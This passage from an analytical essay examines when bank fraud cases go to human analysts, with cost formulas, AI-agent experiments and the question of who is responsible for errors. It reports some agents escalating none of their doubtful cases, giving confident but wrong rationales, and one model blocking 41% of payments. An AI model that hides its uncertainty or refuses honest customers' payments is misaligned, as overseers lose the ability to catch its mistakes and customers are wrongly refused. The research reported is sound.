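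Monzo describes a process that ends in either release or human investigation. The software can clear a customer by itself, but the published process includes no automatic refusals. This makes it a cautious version of the second view, in which the mistakes nobody reviews are mostly missed frauds.

Monzo has deployed three more agents in the past year. One reviews requests to raise a customer's daily payment limit, and two process reports from customers who believe they are victims of fraud. The bank tests each design on many thousands of recent cases. It says building the agents is quick, and most of the time goes into understanding the existing process and agreeing how to change it. Lloyds Banking Group is introducing a similar check on payments to new recipients, according to Business Chief's *Lloyds Unveils AI-Driven Strategy to Combat Financial Fraud*. If a payment looks risky, its Scam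 Check tool asks the customer questions and requests a screenshot of the item they are buying.

### Which cases are worth an analyst's time

The simplest way to choose cases for people is to pass on those where the model is least confident, but this achieves nothing if the analyst can't settle them either. Learning to defer is a family of methods that also estimate how likely the person is to be right. Under this approach, an analyst should sometimes get a case the model would probably get right, if the analyst is even more likely to do so. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), several of whose authors work at the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, explains the approach using fraud at online merchants, where analysts might review 5% of purchases.

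Because mistakes in fraud work have different prices, the comparison should be between costs. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *M* the cost of a missed fraud, *W* the cost of a wrong block and *c* the cost of a review. Let *m* be the share of frauds the analyst misses and *w* the share of honest payments the analyst wrongly blocks. The expected costs of the three options are:

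- approve automatically: *pM*
- block automatically: (1 − *p*)*W*
- review: *c* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*wW*

A case should go to an analyst when review, including the cost of the analyst's likely mistakes, would cost less than the cheaper of the two automatic options.

Suppose a missed fraud costs £500, a wrong block £40 and a review £8. If analysts never made mistakes, reviewing a payment would always cost £8. Approving it would cost more than that on average when the probability of fraud, *p*, is above 1.6%, and blocking it would cost more when *p* is below 80%. Perfect analysts should therefore review every payment between those two points.

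If the analysts miss 50.7% of frauds and wrongly block 12% of honest payments, as the online merchant's analysts did in a test described in a later section, a review costs £8 + £253.50*p* + £4.80(1 − *p*), or £12.80 + £248.70*p*. Review is then the cheapest option only when the probability of fraud, *p*, is between 5.1% and 9.4%. The table gives the expected cost per payment.

| Chance of fraud | Approve | Block | Perfect analyst | Merchant's analysts |
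|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £5.00 | £39.60 | £8.00 | £15.29 |
| 3% | £15.00 | £38.80 | £8.00 | £20.26 |
| 7% | £35.00 | £37.20 | £8.00 | £30.21 |
| 20% | £100.00 | £32.00 | £8.00 | £62.54 |
| 90% | £450.00 | £4.00 | £8.00 | £236.63 |

Most of the range disappears once the analysts make realistic mistakes. Even where review helps most, at a 7.4% chance of fraud, it saves only about £5.80 per payment. In general, the largest possible saving is

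(1 − *m* − *w*) × *MW*/(*M* + *W*) − *c*

The first bracket measures how well the analyst separates fraud from honest payments. It is 1 for a perfect analyst, 0 for one who guesses at random and 0.373 for these analysts. If a review cost more than about £13.80, they shouldn't see any cases.

The rule can justify giving analysts more cases, even at a higher cost per review, if their reviews improve enough. Suppose that calling the customer raised the cost of a review to £15 but cut the share of missed frauds to 10% and of wrong blocks to 2%. Analysts should then see every case with a fraud probability from 3.5% to 27%.

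The riskiest payments are also not necessarily the most worth reviewing, because a person adds little to a case that is almost certainly fraud if software is allowed to block the payment by itself. Where software is not allowed to do this, as in the process Monzo describes, there is no upper risk limit for review, and analysts with the merchant's error rates should see every payment with a fraud risk above 5.1%.

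Which cases analysts should see depends heavily on the cost of a wrong block. At a 20% chance of fraud, the rule blocks the payment automatically, although this stops four honest payments for every fraud. That may be tolerable if the customer can pay another way. But if the decision closes an account, a wrong one might do £1,000 of harm, and the same analysts should see cases with a 35% to 77% chance of fraud. With the merchant's costs of $300 and $80 on a $100 order, and an $8 review, the range is 11% to 28%. A bank that counts only its own losses will set the cost of a wrong block too low and automate too many refusals.

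The calculation also assumes that analysts make mistakes at the same rate on every kind of case. They probably catch obvious frauds more often than subtle ones. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) notes that the earlier deferral research it reviews did not model how passing a case to a person affects that person's accuracy. An analyst who knows that the software could not settle any of the cases in the queue might look more carefully or become suspicious of everybody.

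Finally, *p* has to be a real probability. A bank can't tell from the label "medium risk" whether *p* is closer to 5% or 9%, so Monzo has good reason to get this number from its predictive models.

### Queues, hidden outcomes and unequal analysts

The fixed price of £8 is too simple for a busy team, because each new case delays those behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds this delay to the rule. Its system passes a case to an expert when the expected cost of a machine error exceeds the cost of the review plus that of the future congestion the review causes. In a simple version, where experts finish at most one case per round, the cost of waiting rises roughly with the square of the queue's length, so it is nearly four times as high for a queue of 20 as for a queue of ten.

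In the invented case, if a long queue adds £4 to the cost of each review, the merchant's analysts should see only payments between 6.7% and 8.0%. If it adds £6, they should see none. A bank that followed this rule would automate more decisions on a busy afternoon than on a quiet morning, so two customers making the same payment could get different treatment. That may be efficient, but the bank would find it hard to explain to a customer whose payment the software refused.

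Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, and they tested the method on maths and medical questions. Their results are therefore better evidence about managing a queue than about how well a fraud team would do.

They also address the more general problem of how the software learns where it is reliable. In their model, the system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If the first few reviews of some type of case go well by chance, the software may stop sending such cases to experts and so never get the feedback that would reveal its mistakes. To prevent this, the algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows until enough reviews have come in.

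Customers will often complain when the software releases a fraudulent payment, but the bank may never find out that it blocked an honest one. This is because, as Leitão and colleagues point out, a purchase can only turn out to be fraudulent if nobody declined it. Errors in selective review are therefore hardest to see among automatic refusals, and a low number of recorded errors there is weak evidence that the software is accurate.

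Leitão and colleagues identify a further weakness in some learning-to-defer methods. These train the classifier to specialise in the cases it keeps and to ignore those it passes on. If several analysts are ill, the classifier has to decide cases it never learned to handle. It also can't give analysts a useful score on the cases it passes on. A classifier trained on every kind of case avoids both problems.

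Analysts also differ, so matching each case to the right person might help. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 50 simulated analysts who reviewed applications for bank accounts. The simplest method automatically declined the riskiest 5% of applications, assigned the next riskiest to analysts at random until the team was full, and approved the rest. In mixed teams, this method cut the cost of errors by 16% to 19% compared with the model alone. It also did better than two methods that predicted which analyst would be right about each case. Prediction tended to do better only when the analysts had simpler habits, such as relying heavily on the model's score.

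Better matching did help in a later experiment with teams of nine simulated analysts. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) estimated each analyst's chance of being right about each alert, then used an optimisation program to divide the whole batch without overloading anyone. They report that this cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, the errors on 100 alerts cost as much as 4.58 missed frauds when the classifier decided everything, 4.0 when the analysts and the classifier shared the alerts at random, and 3.4 with the new method.

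A bank can't use these numbers to estimate how much its own analysts would add. Alves and colleagues built the simulated analysts so that, on average, their decisions cost less than rejecting every alert. They therefore assumed that people are useful and tested how best to distribute the work among them. A system like this could also disadvantage the best analyst, because it might assign them the hardest cases and so lower their measured accuracy. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare them fairly.

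### Sixty uncertain payments

Selective review could also use an agent to investigate the uncertain cases and send people only those it cannot settle. Sharma tested this arrangement in July 2026 on PaySim, a synthetic dataset of mobile-money transactions. A conventional classifier scored each transaction from 0 to 1, and Sharma treated scores between 0.2 and 0.8 as uncertain. Sharma then gave the agent 30 fraudulent and 30 honest transactions from that range to investigate.

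The agent used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. It started with only a case number and could request four kinds of evidence: the transaction details, the classifier's score with the five features that influenced it most, the links between the accounts involved, and the distance to similar past cases with known outcomes. It had to consult at least two of these and finish with a verdict of fraud, not fraud or escalate.

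The agent was right in 39 of the 60 cases (65.0%). Labeling every case with a score of at least 0.5 as fraud was right in 43 (71.7%). The agent disagreed with this rule in eight cases. It corrected two of the rule's errors and introduced six new ones, giving a fluent rationale each time.

In all eight disagreements, the classifier's score pointed to fraud, but the agent decided the transaction was legitimate because it resembled a legitimate past case more closely than a fraudulent one. One of them was a withdrawal (CASH_OUT in PaySim) of 411,566.70, larger than about 94% of such withdrawals. The receiving account had started with a balance of zero and had received transfers from nine different senders. The classifier gave the transaction a score of 0.677, and the two features that most influenced this score both pointed to fraud.

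The agent retrieved all of this. Sharma had told it to treat the classifier's score as the strongest single signal, and it called the score "the strongest piece of evidence." It also noted that the nine senders might be suspicious. But the nearest honest example was at a distance of 0.014 and the nearest fraudulent one at 0.072, so the agent went against the score and wrongly returned a verdict of not fraud.

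The agent escalated none of the 60 cases, not even the 21 it got wrong. This is a serious problem for the second view, because a system that can't identify its doubtful cases can't pass them to an analyst. The same problem appears in anti-money-laundering work, where the best version of the system that Torres and colleagues tested on synthetic alerts had an F1 of 0.62 for the decision to escalate. If precision and recall were equal, it would miss nearly four in ten of the alerts that needed a person.

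Sharma then wrote a rule that sends a case to a person if the agent disagrees with the classifier and the classifier's score is at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. Two of the 60 cases met this condition, and the agent was wrong about both. But Sharma designed the rule after seeing these results and tested it on the same 60 cases, so its success is weak evidence that it would work on new ones.

Even taken at face value, the rule would have let 19 of the agent's 21 errors take effect without review. If the reviewer decided both escalated cases correctly, the agent and reviewer together would get 41 cases right, two fewer than the classifier alone. Sending all eight disagreements to a perfect reviewer would raise the total to 45. In the other 15 cases, the agent and the classifier made the same mistake, so a rule that escalates only disagreements would miss them.

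The agent probably had little chance of doing much better, because most of its evidence came from the same data and classifier it was trying to improve on. The Ben-Gurion agent, which improved recall on borderline payments, could query the cardholder's past purchases. Monzo's agent also adds new evidence, because the customer's explanation isn't in the payment data. Access to new evidence may matter more than the choice of language model.

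Sharma's result supports only limited conclusions. The study found no sign that the agent improved on the classifier, but it doesn't establish that the agent was worse. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor the agent or the classifier, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. Sharma also ran only one model, once, with one set of instructions. That model, Llama 3.3 70B, dates from 2024 and is far behind current models.

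The balanced sample also matters because, in the test data, only 184 of the 103,165 transactions that the basic version of the classifier scored between 0.2 and 0.8 were frauds. A score of 0.5 therefore did not mean anything close to a 50% chance of fraud. Because frauds are so rare, Sharma had made each one count for more in training, which tends to inflate the scores. At the invented prices of £500, £40 and £8, the average transaction in this group is so unlikely to be fraud that even a perfect analyst's review would not be worth its cost.

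At the same prices, the agent's eight disagreements would cost £3,000 in missed frauds and save £80 in wrong blocks. But if it made changes at the same rates across all 103,165 transactions, it would miss about 37 more frauds, costing about £18,000, and release about 6,900 honest payments, saving about £275,000. Two corrected errors are far too few to support the estimated saving, but the example shows that an agent can look harmful on a balanced sample and useful on a real queue. A well-calibrated classifier would probably have released most of the honest payments without an agent.

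### Newer models and real payments

More recent tests give the agent a better chance. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 on 16,140 real payments from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The sample included all the confirmed frauds but only some of the honest payments, so about 5% were fraudulent. When the models saw only the current payment, all three scored 14 to 18 percentage points lower on F1 than a conventional classifier.

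Giving the models the customer's recent payments removed much of the gap. GPT-5.4 was still 6.4 points behind and Opus 4.5 was 1.8 behind, but Sonnet 4.6 was now 1.8 ahead. The models could compare a payment with what the customer normally did, and their advantage in precision grew as the history got longer. This supports the idea that an agent needs more evidence about a case, not just another look at the same facts.

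Tan and colleagues then added a way to learn from past mistakes. Each week, a language model proposes new rules based on errors in cases whose outcomes are now known, and ordinary software accepts only the rules that the data support. The agent rates each payment from 1 to 5 and normally blocks those rated 4 or 5. The rules can only block a 3 or release a 4. With this addition, all three models beat the original classifier by 2.7 to 8.0 points. When the researchers instead let GPT-5.4 keep free-form notes on its past mistakes, it ended up blocking 41% of all payments.

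Regular retraining improved the classifier by 4.2 points, which removed part of the agent's advantage. GPT-5.4 with its rules didn't match the retrained classifier, and even Sonnet 4.6's 3.8-point lead over it could have been due to chance. The agent's clearest advantage was on a new type of fraud that the classifiers hadn't learned to recognise. Criminals made 206 coordinated low-value payments of this type in one week. With the customer's history but no extra rules, Sonnet 4.6 caught 38 percentage points more of them than the original classifier did. A bank might reasonably use an agent to find such cases before it has enough examples to retrain its model.

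In live use, the system also can't find out whether a blocked payment was honest, so it has to estimate this from similar payments that it rated 3 and allowed. Coinbase's analysts took no part in the test, so the test doesn't show which of the remaining errors they would have caught.

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, on 24 real cases of cryptocurrency crime. Starting from a few known transfers, the agent had to work out where the money came from and where it went. On average, 81% of the transfers it submitted belonged to the case, and its queries reached 85% of the relevant ones. This is good evidence that current agents can trace money through a long series of transfers. But the task took it as given that a crime had taken place, whereas a fraud team's agent also has to recognise when a customer has done nothing wrong.

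An agent can safely close an alert only if it has looked in the right place. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) examines this using 1,247 computer security alerts. Agents often dismissed real attacks when their searches had returned no records. With each of the five existing approaches, 97 to 208 of the 225 attack investigations included at least one empty search, compared with ten for a redesigned agent. A fraud agent could make the same mistake if it searched for earlier complaints about a recipient under the wrong account number, found none and released the payment.

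The study also recommends judging the share of alerts that reach analysts together with the share of attacks the system misses. The same applies when a bank reports sending fewer cases to its investigators, because the software may have become better at clearing honest customers, or it may be letting more fraud through without review.

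## The third view: an analyst's approval does not settle who is responsible

The first two views concern which cases an analyst should see, and the third concerns who is responsible when one of those cases goes wrong. It holds that making the analyst who approved the decision responsible is often unfair and can leave the cause of the mistake in place. Ruth, an invented analyst, may have approved a bad recommendation, but other people chose the agent, designed its reports and decided how many cases she would get. The industry usually holds the approver responsible. Retail Banker International's *The debate on autonomy*, for example, favours agents that speed up fraud investigations while human experts "retain responsibility for outcomes".

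The disagreement is over how responsibility is divided among designers, deployers, users and institutions. Nobody in this debate proposes to blame the software. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models can't bear moral responsibility, which stays with those four groups.

### How a signature can protect a bad system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green found two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. Second, because policymakers assume that people can, promising human review makes it easier to adopt a system that nobody would trust by itself.

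Green's clearest example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis*. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it can never change a sentence, and that if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't resolve the worry that the score is wrong.

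A bank could contradict itself in the same way if it bought an agent because it investigates better than tired analysts, then called the agent a mere assistant when it made a mistake. According to Green, Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but answered critics by calling it a "second opinion".

The blame then tends to fall on people lower in the organisation. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline, although the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. More careful detective work might have prevented the arrest, but the detectives hadn't chosen the software. Michigan's benefit-fraud system, which a later section covers, is a closer parallel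 to banking.

Green wrote about governments, though he notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. A bank has its own reason to find out whether reviewers catch fraud, but much less reason to find out how many honest customers they wrongly refuse, so Green's worry seems strongest for those refusals.

He would make institutions prove that oversight works before they rely on it. They would first test how ordinary people use the algorithm, then how practitioners use it in a laboratory. They would adopt it only if it improves decisions and people can do the checking expected of them, and they would keep monitoring overrides after launch. They would also have to publish their justification and get approval from the public or an elected body.

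A bank could easily adopt the testing, because it has thousands of closed cases with known outcomes. The public approval would be harder to adopt because it would expose the fraud team's methods, but a regulator could perhaps read the evidence in private instead.

### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) provides a term for what happened to the detective. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

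One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

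Elish also describes Tesla's 2015 proposal that a self-driving car should change lanes only after the driver approved it by clicking the turn signal. An analyst's approval button closely resembles this, because in both cases a click records that a person agreed, whether or not they checked first.

Not every operator ends up in this position. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that the accidents became public after months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

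The comparison with banking is limited because Elish writes about public perception, mostly after famous accidents, and a wrongly refused payment rarely makes the news. But a case file could have a similar effect inside a bank. If a customer complains, the first name a manager finds in the file is likely to be the analyst's, and the file is much less likely to name the person who set the analyst's daily target.

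### Eighty cases in seven hours

Reviewers can still be to blame. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold an overseer morally responsible for preventing a harm only if the overseer can make a real difference, knows enough about the situation, and can choose an action and carry it out. For a fraud analyst, this means having the knowledge, time and authority to disagree. Analysts also shouldn't be penalized for disagreeing.

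Suppose that Ruth reviews 80 agent-written cases in a seven-hour shift. If she takes no breaks, she has 5.25 minutes for each.

**Time.** Banking Exchange's *Generative AI Agentics Poised to Help Mid-Sized Banks Improve Compliance* estimates that an experienced analyst needs 30 to 90 minutes to work through one alert. The trade article promotes agents, so the estimate may be high, but at that rate Ruth could fully reinvestigate between four and 14 cases a day. She has to take most of the agent's work on trust, but she could still use her time well by dividing it unevenly. If she settled 42 cases in 51 seconds each, the online merchant's average, she would have about ten minutes for each of the other 38. The merchant's senior analysts needed about that long to do further research or contact a customer. If the bank expected her to spend ten minutes on each of the 80 cases, she would need more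 than 13 hours.

**Knowledge.** According to *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of agent designs, a reviewer needs the relevant evidence, the proposed action and whatever the agent is still unsure about. Ruth gets the evidence and the proposed action if the report is good. She may not learn what the agent is unsure about, because an agent like Sharma's, which escalated nothing, does not show which verdicts are doubtful.

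**Authority.** Ruth's screen lets her approve, reverse or escalate. If her supervisor returns every escalation and tells her to follow the agent, escalation is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, meaning a choice that makes no difference. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of options affects people's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 members of the public oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, and a computer left one, two, four or six actions available. Those with only one action took the best actions, because the computer had removed the wrong ones, but they felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Two options were enough to restore the feeling. The participants weren't professionals, nothing real was at stake, and a person can feel responsible without being so. Still, the result suggests that a bank can't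 steer its analysts towards a single answer and also expect them to feel that the decision is theirs.

**Penalties.** Suppose the bank requires a ten-minute written explanation for each override but not for each approval. With the error rates from the earlier example, the agent is wrong in four of Ruth's 80 cases. She corrects an average of 1.6 of them and wrongly reverses about 2.3 of the other 76. Explaining these overrides takes her 39 minutes, enough time to review seven more cases. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overruling a system may stop overruling it, even if nobody tells them to. A target for closed cases would discourage overrides further.

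Ruth meets some of these conditions on some cases. If the agent reports that the customer's son is in Singapore with a second card and she refuses the payment anyway, the mistake is hers. If the agent found the second card but left it out of the report, she had no reasonable chance of catching the error in five minutes.

Over 220 shifts in a year, she would approve about 530 of the agent's mistakes and add about 500 of her own. We can learn little about her from these totals without comparing them with her colleagues'. If most of her colleagues would have approved the same 530 reports, replacing her would hardly change how many of the agent's mistakes get approved. Evidence that she misses errors that others catch under the same conditions would be a much better reason to hold her responsible.

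Accounts of this position from fraud analysts themselves are scarce. *AI in Money Matters* (2025), based on interviews with people in the fintech industry, reports that the interviewees were guarded about language models. Accountability and regulation were important reasons for their caution. Some expected to start by using the models for very routine tasks.

### Who could have prevented which error

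Several people at the bank and its suppliers affect what happens to a customer. The model owner in the table is the person at the bank in charge of testing and monitoring the agent.

| Who | What they control | An error that only they could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The decision on one case | Refusing a payment although the report contains the innocent explanation |
| Team that sets thresholds | Which scores lead to approval, refusal or review | Automatically refusing honest customers whom no analyst ever sees |
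| Model owner | Tests before launch and monitoring afterwards | Keeping an agent in use after it has mixed up time zones in hundreds of cases |
| Vendor | The agent's design and updates | Releasing an update that drops old purchases from reports, without telling the bank |
| Executive | Staffing, targets and whether to use an agent | Keeping the load at 80 cases a day after hearing that analysts can't check that many |

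The model owner's role is easy to overlook because each mistake looks like an isolated lapse by an analyst. If the agent mixes up time zones in one case out of 400, Ruth sees the error about once a week and may never notice a pattern. In a team of 50 analysts with the same workload, the error occurs ten times a day. Only someone who looks across all the cases could tell that the agent has a fault.

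Vendors also know things that banks don't. The consultancy Deloitte notes that banks using other companies' agents often have little insight into changes to the underlying models. This doesn't entirely excuse a bank, since it could regularly test the agent on old cases. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that, according to people who work in AI governance, regulators want the organisation that deploys an agent to be responsible for it, not the model's vendor. The same people say that these organisations find it hard to oversee every agent and its decisions.

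*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility between whoever deploys an agent and its provider. The deployer is responsible for giving the agent poor instructions or failing to inspect its work. If the instructions were reasonable but the system didn't follow them, the provider is responsible. The paper covers one person supervising an agent and explicitly excludes deployments run by an institution, so applying its account to a bank extends the argument.

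A money-laundering case illustrates an executive's error. U.S. Bank used software to flag suspicious activity, but it capped the number of alerts and employed too few people to review them. Even careful reviewers couldn't investigate alerts that the software never raised. In 2020 FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent these problems. In a statement quoted by Banking Dive, FinCEN's director said that regulators and LaFontaine's own subordinates had warned him that the caps were dangerous.

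Executives face a similar choice with an agent, because they decide how to use the time it saves. The trade publication RegTech Analyst reports that an agent at one large bank and insurer cut fraud analysts' manual research by more than 70%, and that the analysts handled two to three times as many cases. This may well be a vendor's success story. But if the analysts worked the same hours as before, they spent only a third to a half as long on each case. The bank could have used some of the saved time for longer reviews or more calls to customers.

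### What a named reviewer is good for

Defenders of human review can accept all this and still want an analyst's name on each decision. A customer whose bank has closed their account needs somebody who can explain the decision and change it. Baum and colleagues give this a philosophical basis, arguing that people harmed by an agent can demand reasons from whoever deployed it, even if nobody was at fault. They call this duty to give reasons answerability and distinguish it from blame. The person answering might justify the decision, or admit that it was wrong but explain why blame would be unfair.

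This is a good argument for having a named person, but that person doesn't have to be the one who approved the case. Ruth could explain what she read in the report but not why the threshold was set where it was, and with 5.25 minutes per case she has no time to take complaints. A colleague with the full file, an hour to spare and the power to reopen the account would help the customer more.

Removing the reviewer may remove the last check before a mistake reaches a customer. Green agrees that letting algorithms run by themselves is the wrong response, and Sterz and colleagues cite cases where operators caught a system's errors. However, a last check helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, and the bank has to measure whether it does.

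Green would mostly automate decisions that need little human discretion if the algorithm has proved trustworthy. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide without it. In the mixed cases, he would have people decide by default, with an algorithm's help only if research shows that it improves their decisions. Under this approach, a bank might automate refusing a £30 card payment that the customer can easily retry, but not closing an account. This is compatible with much of the second view, as long as the bank has evidence about its own system.

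A more basic objection is that blaming institutions could let careless individuals escape responsibility. Two recent works take opposite sides. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it. The argument concerns software components, but if it also applied to people, Ruth would be responsible for every report she approved. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would instead place responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent's operating limits, so that firms can't use its apparent reasoning to avoid blame.

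Neither rule works well alone. Making configurers solely responsible would excuse an analyst who ignored plain evidence in a report. Making recipients responsible would burden Ruth, but also the bank, which accepted the agent from its vendor. Baum and colleagues avoid the choice by arguing that one person's greater responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. Two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. The U.S. Bank case fits this view, since FinCEN pursued LaFontaine even after announcing a $185 million penalty against the bank in 2018.

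When responsibility is shared, there is a risk that everyone blames someone else. It would be sensible for the bank to answer to the customer first and then work out internally what went wrong. To do that fairly, it needs a record of which version of the agent ran, what the analyst's screen displayed, how long the analyst had and who last changed the threshold. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* adds that the surrounding systems should create these records as events happen, because an agent's later explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. If the bank keeps only the name of the person who clicked "approve", its inquiry will probably look no further than that person.

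## Experiments with professional fraud analysts

Whether a bank can fairly hold Ruth responsible depends partly on what professional analysts do after a machine has assessed a case, but few researchers have measured this. Some have tested fraud investigators' decision-support tools on untrained crowdworkers, and *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) questions whether such results apply to highly trained staff.

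Two linked experiments used the same three professional fraud analysts and real orders from the online merchant whose review band holds about 15% fraud. The experiments predate investigation agents, so the machine gave the analysts a fraud score and sometimes a list of reasons for it, but never a written verdict.

### Faster decisions, more mistakes

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, selected 1,300 orders from the merchant's review band so that half were fraudulent. The analysts had to approve or refuse each one. In the first stage they saw only the order's details and history. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation listing the six features that had influenced the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

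Three standard methods produced the explanations. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of an order and estimates which changes affect the score. SHAP divides the score among the features using a rule from game theory. TreeInterpreter adds up the effect of each feature along the branches of the model's decision trees.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest orders refused | Average time |
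|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 60 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 45 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 46 s |

The score made the analysts about 25% faster, but their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, to about that of a coin toss. They caught a quarter of the frauds and refused a fifth of the honest orders, so they could barely tell the two apart. Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations than with the score alone, but the difference could be due to chance, and accuracy was still lower than in the first stage.

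The fall in accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Its p-value was 0.08, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the score had no effect. Jesus and colleagues counted anything below 0.10 as significant, but many researchers require a value below 0.05. The first two stages had only 200 orders each.

The explanation methods often gave different reasons for the same order. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared on average fewer than a quarter of their listed features, and even the closest pair, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, shared only about half. LIME listed one feature for almost 90% of orders. An analyst who sees only one of these lists can't tell that another standard method would have given mostly different reasons.

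### The same analysts with a realistic queue

Amarasinghe and colleagues thought this test differed too much from the analysts' real work, so they ran a new one with the true 15% share of fraud and 500 orders in each condition. Analysts could now escalate orders, as they can in their jobs.

The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing features chosen at random and the other listing irrelevant facts, such as the house number, the first letter of the email address or the seconds on the order's timestamp. If analysts did as well with these as with the real explanations, any benefit from the real ones would be unlikely to come from their content.

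| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest orders refused | Escalated | Average time | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 66 s | 10.0% |
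| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 58 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62 s | 9.7% |

TreeSHAP is the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, and every condition from there down also included the score.

This time the score raised the analysts' accuracy, by 5.6 points (p = 0.03). Almost all of the improvement came from refusing fewer honest customers. The share of frauds they caught rose only from 48.6% to 49.3%, which is less than one extra fraud among the about 75 in the 500 orders.

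Roughly four fifths of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating orders less often, and only about six seconds came from deciding faster. The average times include ten minutes for each escalated order. Without this extra time, they are about 44 seconds with data alone and 38 seconds with the score.

The drop in escalations, from about 30 orders in 500 to about 11, may not be a good thing. Escalated orders go to senior analysts, who are the people at this merchant allowed to contact customers. The score contained no new information about the customer, yet it made analysts more willing to decide without anyone contacting the customer. A bank that introduces an agent to free up time for customer interviews could end up with fewer of them, unless it requires interviews for some cases.

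### How the researchers counted money

The last column of the table is a measure that Amarasinghe and colleagues call Percent Dollar Regret. It is the revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions, as a share of what it would have earned if every decision had been right:

Percent Dollar Regret = (*L* + *F*) / *R*

- *L*, the loss from wrong refusals, is the sum of (*β* + *δλ*)*v* over all the honest orders that analysts refused.
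- *F*, the loss from missed frauds, is the sum of *αv* over all the frauds that they approved.
- *R*, the possible revenue, is the sum of (1 + *λ*)*v* over all honest orders.

Here *v* is the value of an order, and *λ* is the customer's expected future spending as a multiple of *v*. Customers returned 2.3 times a year on average, so the researchers set *λ* at 3 to cover several years. With the chance of losing the sale at *β* = 0.5, the chance of losing the customer for good at *δ* = 0.1 and the penalty for a missed fraud at *α* = 3, a wrong refusal on a $100 order costs $80 and a missed fraud costs $300, the same figures used earlier. Escalated orders count as correct.

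Suppose an analyst reviews four honest orders of $100 each and one fraudulent order of $200, and the possible revenue is $1,600. An analyst who gets two of the five orders wrong is 60% accurate, but the merchant's loss depends on which two. If the analyst refuses one honest customer and approves the fraud, the merchant loses $80 + $600 = $680, or 42.5% of the possible revenue. If the analyst stops the fraud but refuses two honest customers, the merchant loses $160, or 10%.

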